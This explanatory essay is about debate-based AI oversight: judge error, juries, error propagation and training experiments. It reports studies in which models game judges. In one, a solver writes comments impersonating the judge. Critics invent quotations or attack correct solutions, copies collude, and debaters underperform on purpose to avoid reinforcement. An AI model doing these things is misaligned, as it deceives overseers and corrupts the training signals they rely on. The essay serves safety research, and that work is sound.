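The theorems about debate treat the judge's ruling on every leaf as correct by definition. If the person who checks the expense claims misunderstands the policy on hotel minibars, that misunderstanding counts as the right answer, and a debater who has read the policy correctly will lose.

The theorems address only one of the two questions Irving separated, which is whether training by debate leads to the full tree's answers. They don't establish whether those answers are safe when people make mistakes at some of the leaves.

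### Slips and blind spots

Suppose the company asks whether all 1,024 expense claims are allowable, and they are. A person who wrongly refuses 1% of allowable claims, independently each time, will judge them all correctly with probability 0.99^1,024, or about 0.00003, so the full tree will almost certainly return the wrong answer.

In a debate, Alice says every claim is allowable, Bob has to name one that isn't, and the person rules on that claim alone. If the person's errors are random slips, Bob can't predict where one will happen, so he wins only 1% of the time. If five people read the receipt separately and the majority decides, his chance falls to about one in 100,000, and the readings take ten minutes in total. Five readings of every receipt would make the full tree right about 99% of the time, but would take 171 hours.

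Errors that the person would repeat are much more dangerous. Suppose the person refuses every claim with a minibar charge, and 1% of the claims have one. That makes about ten blind spots, and Bob needs to reach only one. Once he has learned from past rulings what the person refuses, he wins every time. Ten blind spots with unrelated causes would help him just as much if he could predict them. Using five readers doesn't help if they all misread the rule in the same way.

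Training rewards debaters for finding the judge's blind spots, which researchers call judge hacking. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes a similar effect in safety research done by AI agents, where optimisation shifts the agents' mistakes toward those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

The damage from ten blind spots depends on the question and on who picks the branch. Suppose 700 claims are allowable and the company needs only 600. The full tree returns the right answer, because ten wrong refusals still leave 690. But if Bob can choose which of Alice's 700 claims the person checks, he can pick one with a minibar charge and win, so the debate does not reproduce the tree's answer. If he has to draw at random, as in the sampling protocol, he hits a blind spot only about 1.4% of the time.

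### The judge as a third vote

When a debate is held only where two runs of the model disagree, the judge in effect casts a third vote. A third run could supply that vote without taking any human time. Debate therefore gives better results only if the judge, after hearing both sides, is wrong about the disputed claims less often than a third run would be.

If each run gets one verdict in a thousand wrong, two runs will disagree on about two of the 1,024 claims in a pile. If the judge is right about each disputed claim 80% of the time, all 1,024 final verdicts will be right about 66% of the time, compared with 36% for a single run and 99.7% for a majority vote among three runs. The figure for the vote assumes that the runs make mistakes independently. If a difficult receipt tends to mislead every run, a third run is a poor tie-breaker, and a judge who makes different mistakes is much more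 useful.

### How well people judge

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report five experiments with 507 people in total. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, on ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft. About half of the participants started with a false general belief about their topic. Each participant chose the statement that seemed right, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words.

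Among people who judged a debate on their own, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Another group judged a consultancy, in which a single model argued for whichever statement the researchers had assigned to it. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no real change. A third group read a debate and then answered a related question. They were right 58.4% of the time, but the sample was too small to rule out chance.

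The gain from debate is large, but 57.6% accuracy is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. A judge that accurate would raise the chance of a fully correct pile of expense claims only from 36% to about 42%, although reading a receipt is easier than weighing claims about mirror life. The experiment also provides little evidence about blind spots, because the debaters argued for statements that the researchers had chosen and could not look for claims that people reliably get wrong.

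*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed earlier work in which simple oversight methods seemed to succeed. It found that the human evaluators knew things the models didn't, which probably contributed to the good results. People will lose that advantage as models improve.

People seem to find it easier to judge criticism than to answer a question themselves. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 32 graduates. Some answered multiple-choice questions. Others read two of those answers, wrote a critique and gave their own answer. Others then read two of those critiques and did the same, and so on. On high-school mathematics, accuracy was 66.3% for direct answers, 82.5% for critiques, 90.6% for critiques of critiques and 93.8% one level higher. A majority vote among seven direct answers,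 which takes roughly as much work as the whole chain, reached 85.9%.

The pattern was less regular when a model wrote everything except the last level. On an English reading test, people working alone scored 34.4%, and the model Qwen2.5-72B scored 65.6%. People scored 67.2% after reading the model's answers, 64.1% after reading its critiques and 71.9% after reading its critiques of critiques. These scores were 1.6 points above, 1.6 points below and 3.9 points above the accuracy of the material they read. They did far better than people working alone, but most of the gain came from the model, and they corrected few of its mistakes.

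### How well models judge

Developers can't have a person judge every training debate, so a weaker model often has to do it. Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to eight models, with mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, possibly by chance. The small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, a drop almost certainly too large to be chance. The larger models probably knew many of the facts from training, so they had little to learn from a debate.

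The researchers also instructed models to start from a false belief. Claude Sonnet 4 then chose the true statement 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% after it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. These figures are hard to interpret because the researchers told the models both to answer from the assigned point of view and to revise it if they read strong enough reasons. The models may have differed in which instruction they followed rather than in how well they judged. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment*, an earlier experiment with a similar design, model judges with assigned personas did better than both people and models without personas.

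Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an explanation for the mixed results. They paired strong models with weaker judges on programming problems and visual logic puzzles that a program can mark. A proposer wrote a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and the judge decided whether it was correct. Compared with consultancy, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairings and made no measurable difference in the other two.

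In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic wasn't better at this, and the judge did less of its own checking when it could quote a critic. Among the correct verdicts reviewed, the judge gpt-oss-20B worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one.

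A judge's unaided ability doesn't explain whether debate helped it. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only 12.5% of the logic puzzles unaided and still benefited, while gpt-oss-20B could solve 59% of the programming problems and didn't. Yet *When does debate help a weak judge?*, the researchers' online summary, describes a minimum level of ability the judge must reach. Five pairings are too few to settle whether such a minimum exists.

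If the first account holds, an amplified system has a problem, because the disputed answer, its critic and the judge's assistants may all come from copies of one model. A copy acting as critic is unlikely to be much better at spotting mistakes than a copy acting as judge. Elasky and colleagues suggest measuring how well each spots mistakes before relying on debate. A developer could do this on subquestions with known answers.

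Longer exchanges added little in these tests. With the rebuttals removed, judges in the successful pairings reached the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports a benefit from a third turn, but only after the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its written reasoning and limiting its reply to fifty words.

### When the debaters settle it themselves

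A weak judge has less to do if the models resolve the dispute first, so the protocol from Jiang and colleagues lets either consultant concede. It reached 62.1% accuracy, compared with 49.2% for debate and 57.0% when the consultants wrote their arguments without seeing each other's. Most of the protocol's lead over debate therefore comes from debate doing worse than separate arguments.

The 62.1% also reflects the consultants more than the judges. The researchers used 620 questions on which exactly one consultant started out right, and the consultants ended in agreement at least 96% of the time. When they agreed, the judge accepted their answer in at least 99.5% of cases. Someone who always sided with the better consultant in each pair, without reading anything, would have been right 64.6% of the time.

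With GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 as consultants, the protocol scored 67.6%, ahead of both alternatives. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as consultants, it scored 56.5%, slightly behind separate arguments at 59.3%. GPT-4o was easily swayed and switched from the right answer to the wrong one in 36% of its recorded decisions. Stronger judges did about three points better with debate, presumably because they could follow the dispute.

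A judge in an amplified system should therefore not treat agreement between two subsystems as proof. In these experiments the judge almost always did.

### Questions without an answer key

All these experiments used questions with known answers, so the researchers could tell when a judge was wrong. But debate is meant for questions whose answers nobody can check, such as which of two research proposals would do more to make AI safe. Developers may soon want AI systems to make such comparisons at scale.

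*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well people and models make that choice. Experienced safety researchers scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The team compared each pair's preferences with another pair's scores to see whether they were more than one pair's opinion. The two pairs agreed 53% of the time before the discussions. Agreement rose to 68% after the discussions, counting only preferences held with strong confidence. Some of the original disagreements were substantive, but others arose because somebody had misread a proposal.

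The final benchmark keeps only the 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differ by at least two points out of five. The team estimates human agreement on these pairs at 77%. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preference on 60% of them. Most models were close to chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best available on general tests of AI agents. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way.

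One reader of *TASTE* thought that neither the researchers nor the model was tested fairly, since the researchers seemed to spend only about ten minutes on each proposal and the model couldn't search the web. More time would probably help both. Still, the 77% figure is for the clearest cases, and it measures agreement rather than truth. Experts who share a blind spot will agree with each other. Irving's example from this field is that people love to be optimistic that new safety schemes might work.

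### Juries

Using more judges reduces the effect of random mistakes. If each judge is right 57.6% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 61% of the time with three judges, 68% with nine, and 95% with about 115. If their errors have a correlation of only 0.1, those 115 judges provide about as much information as nine independent ones.

A jury helps against blind spots only if its members have different ones. Suppose each of three jurors has blind spots on 1% of the 1,024 claims, in unrelated places. About three times in four, there will be no claim that a majority gets wrong, so Bob will have nothing to exploit. With five jurors, that rises to 99 times in 100. But if every juror misreads the minibar rule, Bob can still exploit his ten claims, however large the jury. Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues had argued on theoretical grounds that diverse juries could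 reduce judge hacking, and Carro and colleagues tested several versions of the idea.

One study regrouped participants' answers into small juries. It also assembled panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, with some copies instructed to start from a true belief and some from a false one. In a weighted vote, the votes of more confident judges count for more.

| Who decides | Right before the debate | Right after it |
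|---|---|---|
| One person | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| People, weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| Three copies of a model, majority vote | 50.5% | 53.8% |
| Three copies of a model, weighted vote | 52.5% | 55.3% |

The gains were statistically significant for people but not for the models. Increasing the panels from three copies to seven made no reliable difference, as one would expect if the copies make the same mistakes.

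Discussion among the jurors worked less well than a vote. When people discussed a debate in groups, their accuracy stayed at about 62%. When copies of one model had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Judges in the minority changed their answer 53.8% of the time, compared with 5.1% for judges in the majority. When the panels didn't have to agree, judges in the minority with the right answer gave it up more often (25.8%) than those with the wrong answer corrected it (17.7%). *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) suggests reasons why discussion can make model judges worse. A fluent but mistaken judge may persuade the others, and an early argument may shape the rest of the discussion.

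Panels of different models did better. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-member mixed panels from 58.3% to 64.3%, and in these panels judges with the wrong answer were more likely to switch than judges with the right one. The researchers had also given members of the mixed panels different personas, so the benefit may have come from either the personas or the mix of models. They did not test voting in mixed panels.

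The safety researchers in the *TASTE* study gained from talking to each other, perhaps because many had misread something and nobody made them agree. Jury members in an amplified system could likewise point out each other's misreadings and then vote alone.

### Letting the opponent overrule the judge

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes a debate rule for blind spots that nobody can locate. It assumes that people answer at most a small fraction ε of questions wrongly. As in ordinary debate, Alice tries to prove a claim and Bob tries to refute it. But Bob may also choose up to a fraction ε of all questions and replace the human answers to them with any answers he likes. If Alice can still win, her argument doesn't depend on any particular fraction ε of the human answers.

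Suppose ε is 1% of the 1,024 expense claims, so Bob may rewrite ten verdicts. Alice says that at least 600 claims are allowable. The true number is 595, but the person would wrongly allow ten more, so without the rule Alice would win with 605. With the rule, Bob can correct those ten verdicts, and she loses. If the true number is 700, Bob can falsify ten verdicts and Alice still wins with 690.

Under this rule, a win for Alice is good evidence for her claim, but a loss may mean only that a small change could break her argument. For example, if she correctly says that exactly 700 claims are allowable, Bob can beat her by rewriting one verdict.

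Bob can't write down his whole set, because there may be far too many possible questions. Irving borrows a solution from cross-examination.

1. Before the debate, the developer saves a copy of Bob, whom Irving calls Cliff.
2. The developer draws sample questions and asks Cliff which human answers he would reject, to check that he stays within the limit.
3. Alice and Bob debate. Whenever they reach a question for a person, the developer restores Cliff from the saved copy and asks him about it.
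4. If Cliff rejects the human answer, Bob supplies another. Otherwise the human answer stands.

Because Cliff has no memory of earlier questions, he can't adjust his rejections to suit the debate. But he has to know before it starts which answers he will want to reject, and Irving says this could be very hard.

A deeper difficulty is deciding which questions to count when calculating the fraction. If the company handles a million claims a year, 1% is 10,000, which is enough for Bob to rewrite every verdict in this pile of 1,024. A developer could instead count only the questions that trained debaters raise, which are easy to record. But debaters may steer towards strange questions that people usually get wrong, so a 1% error rate in ordinary work is no guide to the error rate on those questions.

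Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure ε when the questions have no answer key. Irving suggested putting more effort into a sample of them, for instance by giving teams of experts more time, and comparing the results. He also suggested raising ε until the system stops making progress on its task, then lowering it a little. This method finds the largest ε that still allows progress, which may be less than safety requires. Irving didn't like it much either, but he expects developers to set many safety parameters this way.

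### When a verdict feeds another question

If a debate settles the root question, a person can read the ruling with some suspicion. Inside an amplified system, the ruling is a sub-answer, and whoever combines it with others may see only a "yes" or a "no". Suppose a claim depends on two sub-claims both being true, and the judge is 60% sure of each. The judge rules "yes" on both, so the combined answer is "yes". But if the sub-claims are independent, the chance that both are true is only 36% by the judge's own estimates.

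The judge could instead pass a probability up to the next level, but that probability would have to be accurate. In the human experiments, post-debate judgments with a reported confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, and they made up only 27.6% of the total. A system that accepted only judgments this confident would have to send most of its disputes to something like a jury or a longer debate, whereas a person with a single question could just decline to decide.

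Whether errors grow on the way up depends on how the parent question combines the answers below it. Suppose a judge rules on nine drug trials and is right about each one 80% of the time, with independent errors. If the parent question is whether most of the trials found an effect, and six actually did, the parent answer is right about 78% of the time, so the errors hardly grow. If the question is whether all nine found an effect, and they actually did, the parent answer is right only 13% of the time.

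Correlated errors can do more damage than this, but stability limits the growth in the error rate to at most a factor of ρ at each level. In the three-level tree of published papers, where ρ is about 3.9, a 1% error rate at the leaves could become 59% at the root. To keep the root error rate below 5% in the worst case, people would have to be wrong about fewer than roughly one leaf question in 1,200. None of the experiments found judges anywhere near that reliable.

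Higher levels may not catch many of these errors. Wen and colleagues gave two small models pairs of answers to critique. When both answers were wrong, Gemma2 9B still found the right answer 13.6% of the time and Qwen2.5 14B only 1.1% of the time. When only one was right, they ended up with the right answer 42.3% and 55.5% of the time, respectively. Larger models might do better, but in a tree built from these models, a mistake that reached one level would usually reach the next.

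A parent may also receive many verdicts from the same judge. According to *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, neither debate nor recursive reward modelling has a good way to combine evidence whose errors are correlated. If a judge has the wrong idea of what makes a good control group, its favourable rulings on nine drug trials are closer to one piece of evidence than to nine. The parent, whether a person or a model, sees a unanimous result and has no reason to doubt it.

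## What happens when the parts are trained together

The proofs about debate describe an equilibrium in which honest debaters do well, but two language models that train against each other may never reach it. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what a developer would have to show. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The argument rests on four claims:

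1. Training has brought the debaters close to the game's equilibrium, so neither could do much better with another strategy.
2. Near that equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate stays low once the agent is in use.
4. The errors that remain can't cause unacceptable harm.

Proofs can support the second claim, but Buhl and colleagues admit that their evidence for the first is weak. Efficient algorithms exist for games of this type when all the strategies fit in a table, but a language model's strategies don't fit in one. The rest of the evidence has to come from training experiments, which were few until recently. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported a benefit that earlier training experiments had failed to show. But the researchers assigned each debater a side, so the training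 couldn't teach a model which answer to give.

### A solver, a critic and a weaker judge

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind let the model choose its own answer. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, the model tries many answers, and training makes the ones an AI judge approves of more likely. Reward hacking means gaining approval by exploiting the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task well.

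A single model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class tried to solve competition-style mathematics problems as Alice and criticised the solutions as Bob. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which didn't change during training and voted eight times on each debate. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the rest. Working alone, the judge solved 66.7% of the held-out problems. Alice's accuracy started slightly below that and soon exceeded it. In the debate runs, the researchers used an answer key only to measure the results.

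| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after hearing the critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's approval and training on true answers:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45.

Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak. They note that this figure is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

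The two-point gain in accuracy is small and matters less than what happened after the peak. Without the critic, accuracy fell while the judge's approval kept rising, but with the critic, accuracy levelled off and stayed there. Developers who need debate have no answer key to show them when accuracy peaks, so they can't know to stop training at that point.

The team tracked the judge's performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a judge that is always right and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to whether the solutions are correct. Ordinary accuracy can hide a failing judge. If 75% of solutions are correct, a judge that approves nearly all of them is right about 75% of the time, but its coefficient is close to 0. The coefficient fell steadily when Alice trained alone and held up for much longer when she faced Bob.

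Without a critic, Alice used crude methods, inserting comments in which she pretended to be the judge or Bob. About 90% of her solutions contained such comments when training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

Other remedies failed. Critics that didn't train alongside Alice did no better than having no critic, which suggests that attaching a fixed critic to an amplified system wouldn't give the same protection. When the researchers had Alice set out her solution in short numbered steps, so that the judge could check one at a time, accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster. This shows that small steps alone don't protect against a model that is being trained to get the judge's approval. It wasn't a test of recursive debate, because no opponent chose which step to examine.

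### Why the critic needed a word limit

In preliminary runs without a length limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer and he soon won almost every debate. The judge tended to believe longer arguments, and Bob had learned to exploit this. According to the team's online summary, Alice's accuracy then collapsed. Bob also had the advantage of replying to a finished solution, while Alice had to prepare for any critique he might write.

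The researchers solved this by penalising Bob for exceeding a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. All three limits gave similar results. The drawback is that some real errors take more than 150 words to explain.

Bob still behaved poorly with the limit in place. His instructions were to act as an honest broker and confirm correct solutions. Early in training he often did, but by the end he rarely conceded, because he received more reward when the judge ruled against Alice. A separate test suggests that he didn't lack knowledge. He learned to classify solutions well when the researchers rewarded him for doing so, but improved only slowly when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the correct verdict.

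The team compares Bob to a defence lawyer who argues as hard as possible whatever the facts. They discard everything except Alice's first answer once training ends, so Bob's false statements matter only if they spoil her training. The same reasoning applies to an amplified system that uses debate to train its subsystems and then lets them answer alone. It fails for debate on conflict, because there the judge's ruling decides which sub-answer goes up the tree, so a critic that fools the judge changes the result directly.

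### When accuracy rises and the judge gets worse

A concurrent study by Wells and colleagues, which Kenton and colleagues discuss, had a similar design but a less reassuring result. The researchers trained a Qwen3 model on mathematics problems against a weaker judge. The solver's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotive language, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones.

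Because training compares several attempts at the same problem, it can still push the solver toward correct solutions even when the judge has become very bad. Suppose the judge approves only 10% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. It rejects most correct solutions, but a correct solution still earns twice as much reward on average as a wrong one.

Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the difficulty of the task. The Qwen model could already solve most of its problems, and they think this is why the other team limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens (words or pieces of words). Their own model had more mathematics left to learn. The limit on critiques probably matters too, since their critic also came to dominate when it could write at length. The critic had the last word in both studies, so that alone can't explain the difference. The models, judges and problems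 all differed, so comparing the two studies can't isolate one cause.

Neither study splits a question into subquestions. Each debate concerns one complete solution, and the critic may attack any part of it. The results show that a critic can keep a solver honest under some conditions, but they don't show how training would affect the way a model splits a problem.

### An extra round for a weaker judge

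Kenton and colleagues compared three arrangements using the weakened judge, whose reasoning they had turned off. Alice hacked this judge fastest when she was alone. Adding Bob slowed the decline in accuracy, and adding a rebuttal from Alice slowed it further. With the rebuttal, Alice's accuracy nearly matched her accuracy with the normal judge and no rebuttal. In preliminary tests, the extra round did not help the normal judge.

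The transcripts are less encouraging than the scores. Against the weakened judge, Bob invented quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem. Alice responded with accusations and wrote in capital letters. The judge still paid more attention to the mathematics than it had without the rebuttal, perhaps because it had two conflicting accounts to compare.

### A strong judge or a large lead?

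Kenton and colleagues say that hacking gets worse precisely when the judge is weaker than the model in training. If hacking depends on the judge's lead over that model, an amplified system could stay safe by giving its judge enough assistants to keep it ahead. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) compared this explanation with a simpler one, that the judge's own quality matters most.

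Wang trained two small models on school arithmetic problems in 12 pairings with different judges and no critic. No pairing raised accuracy by more than about four points, but the judges accepted more answers in every pairing where Wang measured this. The share of the smaller model's answers that one judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while that model's accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. Even the strongest judge accepted an obvious error, in which a model correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

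To measure how badly training had fooled each judge, Wang used

h = (f − f₀) / (1 − f₀),

where f₀ is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted before training and f is the share it accepts later. If the judge started by accepting 20% of wrong answers and ends by accepting 60%, h is 0.5. The judge has lost half of its original ability to reject them. In the last part of training, h was about 0.4 for the best judge and about 0.97 for a small one from the same family.

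Judges that were better at telling right from wrong at the start were fooled less deeply. But in two comparisons that Wang planned in advance, the judge with the larger lead over its model was fooled sooner, which counts against the first explanation. Twelve pairings are too few to separate the explanations statistically, and only one judge was smaller than the model it graded. Similar-sized judges from three families ended up with values of h between 0.37 and 0.85, so similar size does not guarantee a similar h.

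An exploit is also likely to spread. Kenton and colleagues found that learning to please the judge carried over to new problems more easily than learning mathematics did. They suggest this is because the judge makes similar mistakes on every problem, while each problem needs its own mathematics. In a decomposition tree, a phrase that persuades the judge at one leaf would probably work at thousands of others.

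### Training a prover and an estimator

Guan and Hou trained models on a game that does split claims, prover-estimator debate. The questions were multiple-choice and concerned passages of several thousand words. Two copies of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters played the prover and the estimator. Larger commercial models decided which sub-claims were true, and those rulings trained the estimator through the Brier score,

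(y − p)²,

where y is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, and p is the estimator's probability. A perfect estimator scores 0, and one that always says 50% scores 0.25.

Neither role learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed near 0.6. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour barely changed from the original model's. Models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters showed no clear improvement either. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the first sub-claim didn't represent the claim it came from, and the next had no direct connection to the first. The estimator put every probability near 50%, even though it could read the passage.

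Guan and Hou attribute this to a structural mismatch between the game's incentives and gradient-based training rather than to scale, but their results don't establish that. If the incentives had misdirected training, the prover should have learned a bad habit that the game rewarded, but it learned almost nothing. It had little chance to learn, because the procedure updated it only once every five rounds, for up to 100 rounds in the main experiment, and penalised it for moving away from the original model.

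Their own list of limitations also offers simpler explanations, including the small models, shallow trees and lack of direct training in how to split a claim. They didn't build any arguments with hidden flaws, so the experiment can't show whether the protocol copes with obfuscation, which was its purpose. The estimator learned from rulings on sub-claims throughout the tree, which is more help than the protocol provides, since the protocol's judge rules only on the last one. The estimator still guessed, which suggests that the models struggled with the reading.

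The most useful finding for anyone building an amplified system is that the sub-claims drift. The proofs assume that the sub-claims settle the claim above them, so they don't yet apply to a prover that can't produce such sub-claims. Guan and Hou suggest filtering for coherent splits first, training the estimator on those, and only then training the two roles together.

### Playing well without finding the answer

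Larger models might still go wrong. The usual proofs assume that the debaters know how the judge decides, but in training they must learn this from the verdicts. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) analyse that learning problem in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* and find cases in which the wrong answer survives even though both sides play optimally by the usual measure.

In one example, the same yes-or-no question comes up repeatedly. Alice picks an answer and one of two arguments. The first argument always leads the judge to the right verdict. If she uses the second, the judge rules for whichever answer Bob gives next. Alice has a one in four chance of starting with the wrong answer and the second argument. If Bob then repeats her answer, she wins, so she has no reason to change and keeps giving the wrong answer forever.

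Bob's behaviour looks absurd, but it counts as optimal if the measure is his loss in the worst case. In the worst case, Alice has the right answer and the decisive argument, and he loses every round whatever he says. Lechner and colleagues propose counting only the losses that Bob could have avoided. Then

wrong answers ≤ Alice's losses + Bob's avoidable losses.

Under this measure Bob should contradict Alice, and the expected number of wrong answers is at most 1.5. Ordinary reinforcement learning would probably end this deadlock too, because Bob would win as soon as he tried disagreeing. In a second example, though, competing debaters can be wrong half the time even under the better measure, while debaters who cooperate to learn the judge's rule make at most one mistake.

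Errors by the judge do more damage here than in ordinary learning, because debaters never see the correct answer, only a verdict on the debate they had. Suppose the best cooperating debaters would make d mistakes before learning the answers from a perfect judge. Lechner and colleagues prove that for some problems, k wrong verdicts can force a number of mistakes proportional to d × k. In ordinary learning, k wrong labels lead to about k mistakes, plus terms that matter less and less as k grows.

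### A wrong verdict in the next round

In amplification, an error can also spread through distillation, which trains the next round's subsystems on the current round's answers, including those that a debate settled. With Hubinger's combined loss, the same mistake could enter training twice, through the reward for winning and through imitation of the amplified answer.

The expense claims show how this could develop. Suppose the model reads the minibar rule correctly with probability p, and two runs judge each minibar claim independently. If they agree, their answer becomes a training label. If they disagree, a debate decides, and the judge is right about these claims with probability r. The share of correct labels is then

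p² + 2p(1 − p)r = p + p(1 − p)(2r − 1).

If the next model reproduces the mixture of answers in its labels, this share becomes the new p. The model improves each round if r is above one half and gets worse if r is below it.

| Round | Judge always reads the rule correctly | Judge always misreads it |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 99% | 81% |
| 2 | 99.99% | 66% |
| 3 | Almost 100% | 43% |
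| 4 | Almost 100% | 19% |
| 5 | Almost 100% | 3% |

With the bad judge, there are also fewer warning signs over time. By the fifth round, two runs disagree about only 7% of minibar claims, so there are few debates and the system looks more consistent than it did at first. A judge that is right 57.6% of the time, as people were in the experiments by Carro and colleagues, would raise accuracy from 90% to only about 91% in one round.

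Distillation could also correct the error. After the first round, 81% of the labels are correct, so if the new model learns whichever reading is more common in its labels, it will learn the correct one. The result therefore depends largely on whether the trained model still reproduces the minority of wrong answers. To find out, a developer could have people who know the policy recheck a few minibar claims each round, including some on which the runs agreed.

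### Critics that other critics check

The most developed use of trained critics comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained one model to write mathematical proofs and another, the verifier, to find faults in them. The verifier lists any problems and scores the proof 1 if it is complete, 0.5 if it has minor errors and 0 if it is fatally flawed.

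At first, they rewarded the verifier for matching the scores of human experts. That left a loophole, because it could give a bad proof the right low score and invent the reason. So they trained a third model to check whether the reported problems existed and justified the score. The verifier's reward became a product:

reward = correct format × closeness to the expert's score × quality of the criticism.

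The verifier now gets little or no reward for a correct score if the flaw it cites is invented. The average quality of its criticism rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before. But the model that measured this improvement also judged the verifier during training, so some of the gain could be a milder form of judge hacking.

The model that writes the proofs also grades them. The proof determines 76% of its reward and the self-assessment 24%. If it writes a worthless proof, it can earn up to 0.24 by saying so, but nothing by calling the proof perfect. The same incentive could lead a subsystem in an amplified tree to report its doubts before a debate starts.

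The final system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition. Experts checked these proofs, so the results don't depend on the models' evaluations of each other.

DeepSeek's procedure also carries labels forward, as distillation does. To label a new proof, it generates many separate criticisms and uses a vote among several checks to confirm or reject each reported problem. If enough confirmed criticisms support the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If no reported problem is confirmed, the proof counts as correct. The procedure discards the remaining cases or sends them to experts. In the last two training rounds, this process replaced human labelling entirely, and Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgment.

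Repeating the verification catches flaws that a verifier sometimes misses. But if the verifier can't detect a certain kind of flaw at all, a proof with that flaw gets a full score, and the next verifier learns from it to accept similar proofs.

This differs from ordinary debate because nobody earns a reward for defeating an opponent. It also started from expert scores on mathematical proofs, which are easier to get than reliable scores for a transit plan. Still, it addresses the weakness Wells and colleagues encountered, because a critic that makes up objections loses reward.

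### Copies that don't expose each other

In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, one side's gain was always the other's loss, so Bob gained nothing by staying silent. An amplified system can lose this property by accident. Suppose each subsystem earns 1 whenever its answer goes undisputed, and a dispute gives 1 to the winner and 0 to the loser. Two copies then earn 2 between them if they agree but only 1 if they disagree. Training would favour copies that predict each other's answers, right or wrong, and fewer debates would happen. Scoring a critic on every answer, even when the copies agree, would avoid this.

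Copies with goals of their own are a harder problem. The DeepMind team says that debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides try as hard as they can to win, and that already misaligned models could easily collude. It plans to start debate training before models reach that point. An amplified system gives models more opportunities to collude, because copies of one model may fill every role. Buhl and colleagues say the model that stands in for human judges could also collude, by misrepresenting the judges' views to help the debaters. They hope to rule this out by using a model that evaluations show to be incapable of this.

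### Effort that never shows up in training

A critic can also spoil training without coordinating with anyone. Training reinforces only what a model tries, so a critic that never mentions a certain kind of flaw never earns a reward for finding one. Researchers call this exploration hacking when the model holds back to keep a behaviour from being reinforced. Scores may then level off as if the debaters had reached the equilibrium. In work with small models, Brown, Kirch and colleagues found that weaker judges and longer debates slowed the removal of this kind of underperformance, although collusion wasn't the cause.

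Buhl and colleagues therefore want an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that the debaters aren't passing up large rewards. One idea is to freeze Alice and train Bob further. If he still can't take much reward from her, she probably wasn't holding back. Another is to draw many answers from a trusted model and use the best ones to estimate what a sincere effort should achieve. They don't yet know how to make any of these methods reliable. The first also has a problem if Bob is a copy of Alice and holds back too.

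Some evidence suggests that training can overcome plain instructions to perform badly. Kenton and colleagues told Alice to give wrong answers, and at first she did, sometimes revealing the instruction in her solution. After about 20% of the training steps she was ignoring it, and her accuracy eventually peaked at a similar level to before. They call this a mild test. A model that fails only because it was told to has no other reason to keep failing when training rewards correct answers.

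### Once the system is in use

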